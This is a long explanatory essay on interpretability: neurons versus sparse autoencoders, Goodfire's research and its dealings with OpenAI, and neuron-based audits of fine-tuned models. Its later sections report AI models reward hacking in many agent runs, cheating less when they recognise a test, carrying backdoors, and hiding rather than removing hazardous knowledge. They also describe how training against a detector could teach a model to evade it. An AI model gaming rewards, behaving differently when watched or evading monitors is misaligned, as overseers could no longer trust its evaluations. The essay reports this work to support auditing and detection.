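Training presumably arranges the vectors much better than this, but some connections will still be accidents. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this would happen even if researchers had a perfect set of features. They use the term "interference weights" for links between two interpretable parts that do nothing useful or even harm the model's performance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many links between features that never fired together over millions of tokens.

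A large dot product between a Colorado neuron and a tax neuron doesn't show that the model connects Colorado with tax. Researchers have to check what happens when both neurons are active. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study this problem and scored each connection on how much it affects the output and whether the effect is helpful. Their argument applies to neurons as much as to learned features, since both pass information through the same residual stream.

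### One job per neuron is not one neuron per concept

Cammarata claims that each neuron has one job, so if you pick a neuron, you can usually say what it does. People in this debate confuse that claim with another, that each concept has one neuron, so if you pick a concept, you can find its neuron. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because a concept could involve several neurons even if each neuron has only one job.

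Suppose a layer has three neurons, each with one clear job. One fires when somebody makes a claim, another when the claim is false, and the last when the speaker knows the facts. All three fire when somebody lies:

| Situation | Claim made | Claim false | Speaker knows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistake | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lie | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every label is correct, but none mentions lying, so a search of the labels for "lie" would find nothing. The three activations together are still enough to identify a lie. A later neuron could add them, subtract 2 and apply ReLU, which would give 1 for the lie and 0 for the mistake and the honest answer.

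A dictionary could be useful here even though every neuron is readable. Describing a lie with the three neurons adds 3 to the sparsity penalty, while a single feature for the combination adds only $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. If lies are common enough in the training data, an SAE may well learn a feature for them that somebody could then label. But for the same reason, it may learn a feature for mistakes, or for any other common combination, whether or not the network uses it. It may miss lying altogether if lies are rare.

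In Transluce's capitals circuit, three neurons push the model towards the answer "Austin", and the description of one of them is words ending in "un". That may be a good description, since "Austin" sounds as though it ends that way. But a search of the descriptions for "Austin" would miss this neuron, and the team found it only by tracing which neurons affected the answer.

Whether the lying example counts as superposition depends partly on the definition. It has four concepts and only three neurons, so by that count it could qualify. Cammarata would presumably call it composition, because the network has combined parts that all relate to lying rather than unrelated ones. The dispute is only about words unless the combination means something its parts don't suggest, as it would if neurons for rivers, kings and bread together stood for Tuesday.

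### How superposition could survive readable neurons

Neel Nanda still thinks superposition is real, which might seem hard to reconcile with readable neurons, even by his own definitions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes his glossary, where superposition in neurons implies polysemanticity. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to help represent more than one.

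About 10% of neuron poles have no single main job by Cammarata's own figures, and superposition could be common among them. It could also be common in the residual stream, where his figures don't apply. Someone could accept most of his observations and still believe in superposition for either reason.

A more troubling possibility is that the network spreads a concept very thinly over many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda found that interpretable features usually combine a great many of them. Suppose a concept has a direction of length one, spread evenly over 10,000 neurons. Its weight on each neuron is then 0.01. If the concept is present with strength 5, it changes each neuron's activation by only 0.05. An agent labelling one of these neurons from its strongest activations, which might be around 8, would never notice. But a later component that adds up all 10,000 changes with the same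 weights recovers the full signal:

$$10{,}000\times 0.05\times 0.01=5$$

So researchers could label every neuron correctly and still miss the concept entirely. A label describes a neuron's main job, and it remains correct even if the neuron also contributes slightly to something else.

Goodfire's pruning experiment counts against this picture. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest expert neurons, the loss rose by 2.9%. It should have risen far more if most of the model's knowledge were spread thinly over weak activations. But the model could still have lost a rare concept without much change in the average loss.

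The best reply from Goodfire's side is that a combination can affect the model's output only if something later in the network reads it. Cammarata used this argument against the circuit that seemed to hide a car in dog neurons. If a neuron reads the combination, that neuron should fire when the combination occurs. In the lying example, an agent labelling the later neuron would find that the neuron fires on lies, even though no earlier neuron's label mentioned lies.

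This also makes the search much more manageable. A layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, which form about 2.8 trillion possible groups of three, too many to check. But the next layer has only 25,600 neurons that could read those groups. Instead of guessing which combinations matter, researchers can label the neurons in the next layer and trace each one's inputs backwards, much as Tigges and colleagues do when they look for the subcircuits around a neuron.

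The reply is weaker when something other than a neuron reads the combination. An attention head could use it to select which token to attend to, or the final matrix could turn it directly into scores for the next word. Even if later neurons do read the combination, thousands of them could each respond slightly. Then none of them would have "lie" as its main job, and going one layer further might not help. So the reply is convincing only for combinations that the network eventually gathers into one neuron.

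Factual recall seems to fall somewhere in between, because Shone and Dunlap found facts spread over many neurons, most of them related to those facts. This supports Cammarata's view that the combinations aren't arbitrary, but it is also a clear exception to "one neuron per concept".

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of steering vectors that each steered a language model well towards their own task, but steered it towards an unrelated task when added together. He also trained a single vector that steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. A neuron adds a fixed vector at varying strengths, so in principle two correctly labelled neurons could have a joint effect that neither label suggests.

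This is also a problem for SAEs, perhaps a worse one, because an SAE describes every activation as a sum of features and treats a larger value as more of the same concept. Hewitt's experiments show that real language models can process directions in ways that no list of separate meanings would capture, whether the list comes from neurons or from an SAE's dictionary. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because he trained his vectors to behave this way.

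### What a fair comparison would require

To decide between neurons and dictionaries, researchers would need to compare them with the same number of active units, the same labelling effort and the same task, because each of these makes a large difference. By the count inneratom-ai uses, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token, while the Gemma SAEs described earlier used between 80 and 320 features. But SAEs also lose information, and the neuron count allowed only a 2.9% rise in loss, so researchers should vary the number of units for both and compare their performance at each size.

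Differences in labelling effort are easier to overlook. Transluce chose each neuron description from 20 candidates, based on how well a specially trained model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Goodfire had agents run experiments on its neurons. If SAE features get one quick label from a few example texts, neurons may perform better just because they were studied more carefully. The *AxBench* detection results showed how much poor labels can reduce the performance of SAE features.

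Transluce's agreement test comes closest to a fair comparison of neurons and SAEs, because it used the same task, attribution method and circuit size for both. But it measured only whether the chosen units preserved the model's choice of verb, so it didn't test their labels. It also used ordinary SAEs instead of transcoders, which are the more natural alternative to neurons for tracing circuits through MLP layers. On the capitals task, Transluce showed that neurons could give an explanation similar to the one from Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, but it didn't test the two methods on the same model.

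Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic also left out a comparison when it introduced its cross-layer transcoders. It compared them with neurons selected by activation strength, but not with neurons selected by the gradient-based method it used for the transcoders. A neuron can fire strongly without affecting the answer, so selecting by strength puts neurons at a disadvantage. Arora and colleagues want every new dictionary method to include a proper comparison with neurons, which seems reasonable because it would take little extra work.

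*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most. The neurons did worse both at capturing what the network did and at making it understandable. This is a reason not to assume that neurons are always the natural units. However, AlexNet dates from 2012, making it even older than InceptionV1, whose deep layers Cammarata thinks trained badly, and the comparison was with principal components rather than a sparse dictionary.

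Shone and Dunlap have also compared neurons with trained tools for detection and steering, and the results were good enough to justify a larger test. In the most useful version, researchers would train transcoders on a large, dense language model and give the same agents equal time to label its neurons and the transcoder features. Other agents would then get one of the two sets of labels, along with the activations, and predict how the model's behaviour would change when researchers altered a prompt or switched off part of the network. Some of the prompts should require combinations like the one for lying. If transcoders did better only on those prompts, researchers would have a good reason to keep training dictionaries even if nearly every neuron had one job.

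## What follows for Goodfire's research and business

The comparison between neurons and dictionaries matters more to Goodfire than to most, because its first products were SAEs. In September 2024, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, announced in *Understanding and steering Llama 3* a desktop interface that let people inspect and adjust the features of Llama-3-8B. His team had tried many settings and datasets for the SAE behind it, and chose a dataset of a million chat conversations.

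In December, Goodfire (2024) did the same for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. It published a map of the features at one intermediate layer and let programmers steer the model through an API, a service that other software can call. Goodfire named the product Ember and listed the Japanese internet company Rakuten and the safety lab Apollo Research among its early users. It then gave away the SAEs in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Goodfire also trained two SAEs on the reasoning model R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, and found features for behaviors such as backtracking.

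Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, described this work in terms Cammarata now rejects. The summary of Sequoia Capital's interview with him, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, credits the company with "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". But Ho and Cammarata could both be right, because companies usually train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream rather than on MLP neurons.

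Goodfire had deprecated its SAE interface and API by February 2026, according to an update to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. That was eight months before Cammarata's essay, so the neuron claim did not cause the deprecation. By then Goodfire was working on other things, including the geometry of what models represent.

### Curves in the residual stream

An ordinary SAE feature has a single direction, and a larger value means more of the same concept. That suits a concept like "this text is legal", but many things have more structure. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives the colour wheel, road networks, family trees and the months of the year as examples, and argues that models reflect such structures in their internal representations. In May, Goodfire (2026) published a series of posts on these shapes, which mathematicians call manifolds.

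The months are the easiest case. Suppose a model stores the time of year as a point on a circle, in a plane spanned by two directions $p$ and $q$ at right angles:

$$x(\theta)=\cos\theta\;p+\sin\theta\;q$$

January is at 0 degrees, February at 30 and so on, so December ends up next to January. An SAE can cover this circle by placing $k$ features around it and letting the nearest one fire. On average, this loses the following share of the squared length:

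$$\frac12-\frac{k}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{k}$$

If only one feature fires at a time, the loss is 18% with four features, 2.3% with 12 and 0.6% with 24. The SAE could describe the circle perfectly with just four features, along $p$, $q$ and their opposites, by letting two fire at once. But then the activations add up to about 1.27 on average, compared with about 1 for a single nearby feature, so training will tend to split the circle into pieces unless the sparsity penalty is very weak.

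Covering a surface takes far more features than covering a curve. Twelve features are enough to put every point on a circle within 15 degrees of a feature, but a sphere needs at least 59 for the same coverage.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* accompanies *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a paper by Bhalla, Fel and ten colleagues. The post concludes that straight lines can capture curves, with complications, and compares the features to the blind men in the proverb who each touch one part of an elephant. In the months example, someone reading the dictionary would find a feature for early spring and another for late autumn, but nothing labelled "time of year" and no indication that the features form a ring.

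Goodfire has since introduced a family of block-sparse methods, which still learn a dictionary but group its directions into blocks. The usual way to do this is to charge the penalty for the length of each block's activations instead of their sum. For the circle, that length is

$$\sqrt{\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta}=1$$

at every time of year, so training no longer gains anything by breaking the circle up. These methods address a fault in SAEs that has nothing to do with whether neurons are readable.

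### Neurons on a curve

The neuron work is compatible with the geometry work, because a neuron can do one clear job on one part of a curve. Tigges and colleagues nevertheless present the two as alternatives. They write that if individual neurons had rarely played identifiable roles, the meaningful units might have been clusters of neurons, or directions and manifolds. One of them, Matthew Kowal, also worked on the manifold paper.

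Take a gated neuron that reads the circle of months. Let its gate vector point towards January and its input vector towards April, 90 degrees further round. At high activations, the neuron multiplies its gate and input values, so as long as the gate is open its activation is roughly

$$\cos\theta\,\sin\theta=\tfrac12\sin 2\theta$$

The gate is open from October to April. During that time, the activation is positive in February and March, negative in November and December, and zero in October, January and April. An agent would label the positive pole "February and March" and the negative pole "November and December". Both labels would be right, and Cammarata would count two poles with one job each. A second neuron with both vectors reversed would cover May, June, August and September, and other neurons could cover the remaining months.

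These neurons look a lot like the SAE's pieces of the circle, but unlike those pieces, they are part of the network's own computation. In this picture, the residual stream contains a curve, each neuron responds to a stretch of it, and Goodfire's two research programmes describe different parts of the same model.

They pull apart when someone asks how the model uses the curve. Feucht and colleagues, in the geometry series, found a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. For instance, a model could put each number on a circle according to its last digit, with 36 degrees per unit, so that 27 and 37 land on the same point. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles $A$ and $B$, and a network can do that with products:

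$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$$

Gated neurons are well suited to multiplying two values. One neuron could take $\cos A$ as its gate value and $\cos B$ as its input value, and a partner with the opposite gate could take over when the first gate closes. The first neuron's positive pole would fire most strongly when both numbers end in 0, and its negative pole when the first ends in 0 and the second in 5. An agent could describe this firing pattern perfectly without mentioning addition. The real module may differ in detail, but any similar mechanism would leave a researcher with accurate labels for the neurons and no explanation of what they do together.

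The lying example had the same problem, but here the missing piece is a geometric shape, a circle. A researcher who knows about the circle can predict what the neurons should do for every pair of digits, while one who has only the labels would need to notice that a few dozen odd-looking number neurons all read from the same two planes. Tigges and colleagues would find some of this by tracing subcircuits. They also cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues among work that treats neurons as meaningful units, so they evidently see the approaches as compatible.

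The choice of unit also matters for steering. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so strengthening it moves the stream along a straight line. A straight line from January to April leaves the circle of months. Halfway along it, the signal has only 71% of its normal strength, and halfway from January to July it has none. Wurgaft and colleagues report in the geometry series that steering along the curve changes behaviour more cleanly than ordinary steering vectors do. Doing this with neurons would require adjusting several at once, in proportions that depend on the curve.

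### Which lines of work would change

Goodfire's researchers have said that neurons let them study a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy". They have not announced plans to drop any of the company's other methods, so the consequences for each one have to be inferred.

The most obvious dictionaries to drop are those for MLP neurons. Goodfire would save the cost of training them, but little of the cost of labelling. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, or about 4.6 million poles at two per neuron. Eighty dictionaries of the size that Korznikov and colleagues used would have about 5.9 million features. If an agent could study a pole for ten cents, labelling the whole model would cost around $460,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI but more than most university groups could afford.

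Using neurons takes less work in the long run because their labels last. Two SAEs trained on the same model learn different features, so each new SAE needs new labels. A model's neurons don't change after training ends, so everyone who studies the model can use the same list. Goodfire published a neuron atlas with its November paper, and such an atlas becomes more useful as other groups correct and expand it. Some questions will still take a lot of work to answer, since inneratom-ai found that larger models use more neurons on each token.

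Labels could also help researchers monitor a model during training. A neuron keeps its place in the network from one saved copy to the next, which makes before-and-after comparisons easy. But Cammarata says neurons grow new offshoots as they train, so an old label may be out of date. Relabelling all of Llama 3.3 70B at 100 points in training would cost $46 million at the same price. It would be cheaper to compare each neuron's weights between copies and have agents relabel only the neurons whose weights changed a lot.

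Parameter decomposition is a harder case. This method splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. In a simple version, it writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

and trains the parts so that only a few of them matter on any one input. Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. An MLP layer already comes in pieces rather like this, because each neuron reads along its own vectors and writes along its own output vector. If neurons were the natural units, decomposing an MLP layer should mostly give the neurons back. The Goodfire result that Linsefors cites, with fewer working parts than neurons, suggests that some neurons do their work in groups or do very little. This is mild evidence against treating the single neuron as the basic unit, and it comes from Cammarata's own company.

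In attention layers, the neuron claim changes nothing. An attention head compares two tokens $x$ and $y$ with a score that, leaving aside scaling and the encoding of position, is

$$(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y)$$

Rotating the outputs of both matrices in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own, and researchers can't read them as they would neurons. Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, expects to use weight decomposition for this part of the network. He could accept Cammarata's figures without changing his plans.

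Geometry research is also mostly unaffected, because it concerns the residual stream. Labelled neurons should still make it easier to find which parts of a model read a given curve. For a curve that represents months, searching for neurons that respond to months would be a quick way to find candidates.

Goodfire's work on training models with signals from their own internals could gain something, but with a risk. In this approach, a detector reads the model's activations during training, and the model loses reward when the detector finds something unwanted. The company has built probes for reward hacking (gaming the training task), which could supply such a signal. Probes need labelled examples but neurons don't, as Shone and Dunlap point out. Suppose the trainers subtract some multiple $c$ of a neuron's activation $a$ from the ordinary reward $r$:

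$$r'=r-c\,a$$

Training can raise $r'$ by making the model behave better, or by changing the neuron's gate vector so that it stops firing on the bad behaviour. The second change may be much easier. Freezing the neuron's weights wouldn't fully solve this, because training could still change the input it gets from earlier layers. Probes have a similar weakness, but training against a neuron could also make its label inaccurate for everyone who uses the atlas. It would be safer to keep some neurons out of the reward and use them only for checking.

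### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. During the summer, OpenAI's staff had been struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's companion article about Altman's interest in Cammarata's work said the discussions concerned a possible acquisition or partnership.

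In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays reporting that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

The sum shows how badly OpenAI wanted help understanding its models, but it is weak evidence that neurons are readable. The contacts began in the summer, before Cammarata published his essay in October, so the public reaction to it can't have prompted them. A buyer would also have acquired Goodfire's staff, software and other research. Still, Altman's interest gives Goodfire a financial reason to hope that the neuron claim is correct.

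OpenAI and Goodfire did reach a smaller agreement. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models from inside the company: Goodfire, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI evaluation group METR. Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

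Under the agreement, assessors get the access each evaluation needs. This can include copies of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals on the company's own platform, aiming to monitor, debug and align training runs. OpenAI has not specified whether they will work with neurons, probes or something else.

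Access matters more for neuron research than for many other kinds of evaluation, because reading a closed model's neurons requires its weights, whereas anyone can test the model by sending it prompts. If the neurons already in every model can be read without training a dictionary, trained dictionaries will no longer be a scarce asset. Good agents and permission to look inside models will be scarce instead, and Goodfire now has some of that permission at a leading lab.

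But Goodfire's role differs from that of an outside auditor. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's assessments, and that Goodfire will publish findings as the collaboration progresses. Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI is much more specific. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

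Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise promises independent conclusions for the public as well as the company, after six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. That seems fair. A contractor can do a lot for safety, particularly if it catches a problem during training, but outsiders shouldn't take its silence as evidence that a model is safe.

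### Who benefits if the claim is right

Goodfire sells help with understanding AI models, so it gains when customers believe that models can be understood. It also employs Cammarata and everyone else who worked on the November paper. But the claim that neurons are readable also goes against some of the company's interests. It makes Goodfire's early SAEs look less necessary, and if anybody can read neurons without a trained dictionary, competitors can too.

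Shone and Dunlap, who support the claim from outside Goodfire, are independent of its staff but not of its investors, because they worked in Anthropic's Fellows Program and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire. Anthropic would also have a reason to resist the claim to protect its scientific reputation, since it published the best-known case for superposition and much of the early work on SAEs. These pressures probably roughly cancel, and Shone and Dunlap's experiments can be judged on their merits either way.

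The OpenAI work creates a different conflict of interest. Goodfire is examining the models of a company that recently considered buying it, while one of its investors is that company's main rival. This gives Goodfire reasons to keep OpenAI happy and OpenAI reasons to be careful about what it shares. The assessment protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which should help with the most obvious problems.

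Open models offer better protection than disclosure does because outsiders can check the results. Goodfire ran its November experiments on a model that anyone can download, and within three weeks inneratom-ai had published a less favorable recount. Nobody outside OpenAI will be able to check Goodfire's findings there in the same way.

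## Using neurons to find hidden behaviour in a model

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on its own data) and publishes the result. An auditor has both versions and suspects that the fine-tuning taught the model something the company hasn't mentioned. This is a simple case of an alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has hidden harmful behaviours or goals. On 23 November 2026, in the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested how much the neurons that both versions share could help such an auditor.

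### A neuron audit, step by step

The auditor first has to find out roughly what the neurons do. For some models, labels already exist. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote them at low cost, and they scored about as well as a human expert's on automated tests.

Automated descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire, and the one for the John neuron didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap therefore choose neurons using these descriptions together with the passages that make each neuron fire most strongly and the words it promotes according to the J-lens. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search makes the choice.

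The auditor then compares the two models neuron by neuron, which is possible because each neuron keeps its place during fine-tuning. Say a neuron's activation and output vector are $a$ and $w$ in the base model, and $a'$ and $w'$ in the fine-tuned one. On a given token, its contribution to the residual stream has changed by

$$a'w'-aw=(a'-a)\,w+a'\,(w'-w)$$

The term $(a'-a)\,w$ is the part of the change that comes from the neuron firing more or less strongly, and $a'(w'-w)$ is the part that comes from a change in what the neuron writes. If the second term is small, the auditor can keep using the base model's output labels.

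It is probably small in most cases, because Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. This agrees with earlier research, which mostly found that fine-tuning adjusts existing abilities and rarely creates new ones.

Other tools for comparing models involve more training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes one method that trains an SAE on the base model and uses its features to compare the base model with the fine-tuned one. Another trains a correction term that makes the base model's MLP layers imitate those of the fine-tuned model. With neurons, the auditor can add up the changes in the equation above to get the exact difference between two MLP layers without training anything.

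The auditor still has to choose which texts to run, which is a serious problem when looking for backdoors. A backdoor is a flaw that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. If none of the auditor's texts contains the trigger, the neurons behind the backdoor may behave almost normally. But the weights have changed whether or not the trigger is present, and Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that look for the trained behaviour in the weights.

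An auditor who compares a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning will find too many differences. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and fine-tuning can shift nearly all of them a little. If, hypothetically, one neuron in 1,000 passed the auditor's threshold for reasons unrelated to any hidden behaviour, there would be about 459 false leads. A single changed neuron is therefore weak evidence, and the auditor should look for several that make sense together.

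For example, neurons for shares, borrowing and quick profits might now fire more strongly, even in conversations about cooking, while a neuron for warnings fires less. The auditor might then guess that the company trained the model to recommend risky investments. They can check by asking the model for financial advice. They can also switch off the neurons that fire more strongly and see whether the advice becomes sensible again, or strengthen the same neurons in the base model and see whether its advice gets worse.

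These experiments need a control, because disturbing any part of a model can change its behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. They built one steering direction from the six questions in an earlier Anthropic study of "sleeper agents", and it worked no better than random directions. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss damage that steering did to a model's written answers. So an auditor should also switch off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The auditor should read what the model writes each time, since a bad recommendation might disappear only because the model can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

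Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The auditor in the investment example, by contrast, can get ideas for what to test from the changed neurons.

### What the Anthropic Fellows found

Before auditing anything, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with other tools for detecting harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both results are plausible. A keyword search for "kill" flags a programmer's question about killing a frozen process, while a neuron deep in the network can respond to the rest of the sentence. A trained classifier can also use that context, and it can learn how to weight each part of the activations from its labelled examples.

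Someone with a good collection of harmful examples should therefore probably train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when there are no examples yet, which is often the case at the start of an audit.

The neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. Matching those methods is a modest standard for controlling a model, since a plain prompt steered better than any other method in *AxBench*. The prompt's advantage matters less in an audit, because the auditor wants to know whether particular neurons cause a behaviour, and a prompt can't show that.

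Shone and Dunlap then tried their auditing methods on three kinds of model organism, models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. One kind had backdoors. Another had emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The third had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. In a well-known example, a Qwen model developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

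The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in these models. Subliminal learning is the most interesting case because reading the training data doesn't help. An auditor could study the lists of numbers for weeks without thinking of cats, but a change in a cat neuron would give them a lead.

In a separate case study, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and that neurons help explain how.

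### Simpler ways to compare two models

Auditors can learn a lot about how two models differ without looking at neurons. The simplest method is to have a language model read both models' answers and describe the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this method did about as well as one based on SAEs, and that the behavioural differences it found were usually more abstract.

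*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token, even on text unrelated to the hidden behaviour. A model with a hidden tendency to talk about cats may never mention them when someone asks about the weather, but it might still give "cat" a slightly higher probability than the original model does. The method collects the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. It found hidden objectives in harder settings where an earlier method had failed.

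The Activation Difference Lens, or ADL, compares the models' internal activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced it and tested it on 33 model organisms. The team ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and took the average difference in the residual stream, halfway through the network, at each of the first five tokens:

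$$\bar\delta_j=\mathbb{E}\left[h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j-h^{\text{base}}_j\right]$$

They turned these differences into words and also used them as steering vectors. For the Qwen model trained on numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes began its answer with a cake recipe, although the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

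An AI agent with these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

So neurons have strong competition. Some fine-tuning may also suit other methods better. LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning, changes a weight matrix along only a few directions. In the extreme case of one direction $u$, it changes the output vector of neuron $i$ by

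$$w'_i-w_i=v_i\,u$$

where $v_i$ is a number that differs from neuron to neuron. Thousands of neurons may then shift slightly in the same direction without any of them standing out. A method called Watch the Weights, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes, computes the main directions of the weight change and should find $u$ almost immediately. Someone who compares neurons one at a time could miss it unless they thought to add up the changes.

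We don't yet know which method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that researchers scored Watch the Weights on how many triggered inputs it caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, but scored ADL on how well an agent described each model's training. These scores can't be compared, so ranking neuron audits would require running all the methods on the same models.

Neurons have one clear advantage over methods that look only at outputs. *Diff Mining* can show that a model has become more likely to say "cat", but an auditor who finds neurons that seem responsible can switch them off and check whether the change disappears.

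### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

An auditor often has no second model to compare with, or wants to catch bad behaviour while it is happening. Companies mostly try to catch it by monitoring what a model writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic's interpretability team expects this monitoring to become less reliable (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

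Goodfire mainly uses probes for this problem. Its September 2026 paper, *Models know when they’re reward hacking*, describes probes for reward hacking. The team wrote simple code examples and used the difference in means to find a direction in the activations that accompanies hacking.

The direction might have picked up an incidental feature of the examples, such as a style of code. To check, the team looked for ordinary internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its pictures. Neither resembles the examples, so the direction probably does have something to do with gaming a measure.

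Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common benchmarks for agents. These figures seem to include some fairly mild behaviour, such as reasoning about hidden tests, as well as cases where a model copied a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem. More importantly, the probes detected cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data. They also need little enough compute to run in real time, while having a second language model read everything would be slow and expensive.

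A small experiment suggests that probes aren't always worth using. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, with a bug planted in the answer-checking program. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks on the output, such as string matching. The model only learned obvious hacks, though, and Goodfire's probes are meant for cases that monitors can't detect from the text.

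A probe is probably a better detector than neurons once an auditor knows what to look for. But a probe has to be trained on examples, and someone has to think of reward hacking before they can write examples of it.

### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

Anthropic has a tool that doesn't require such a guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together. One receives a vector of activations from the model under study and writes a short description of it. The other is trained to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. As with an SAE, training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the vector in words instead of features.

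This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The team first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was enough to explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced it only slightly, so the descriptions don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

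The most striking results concern Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. Like Claude Sonnet 4.5, other models may behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a test that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If a model does react this way and doesn't mention it, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

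Anthropic's team ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions within Anthropic, or two sessions out of 50, and in both the user was designing evaluations.

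Counting a response when any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, independently of the others, the share of responses flagged by mistake would be

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

The team therefore also checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards believing that it was being tested, and fell when they steered it the other way. When they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried, though some of the differences were small. These results are good evidence that the NLA detects something related to test awareness, but they don't show how strongly the model believed it was being tested. On one evaluation, the NLA also missed awareness that the model had expressed in writing.

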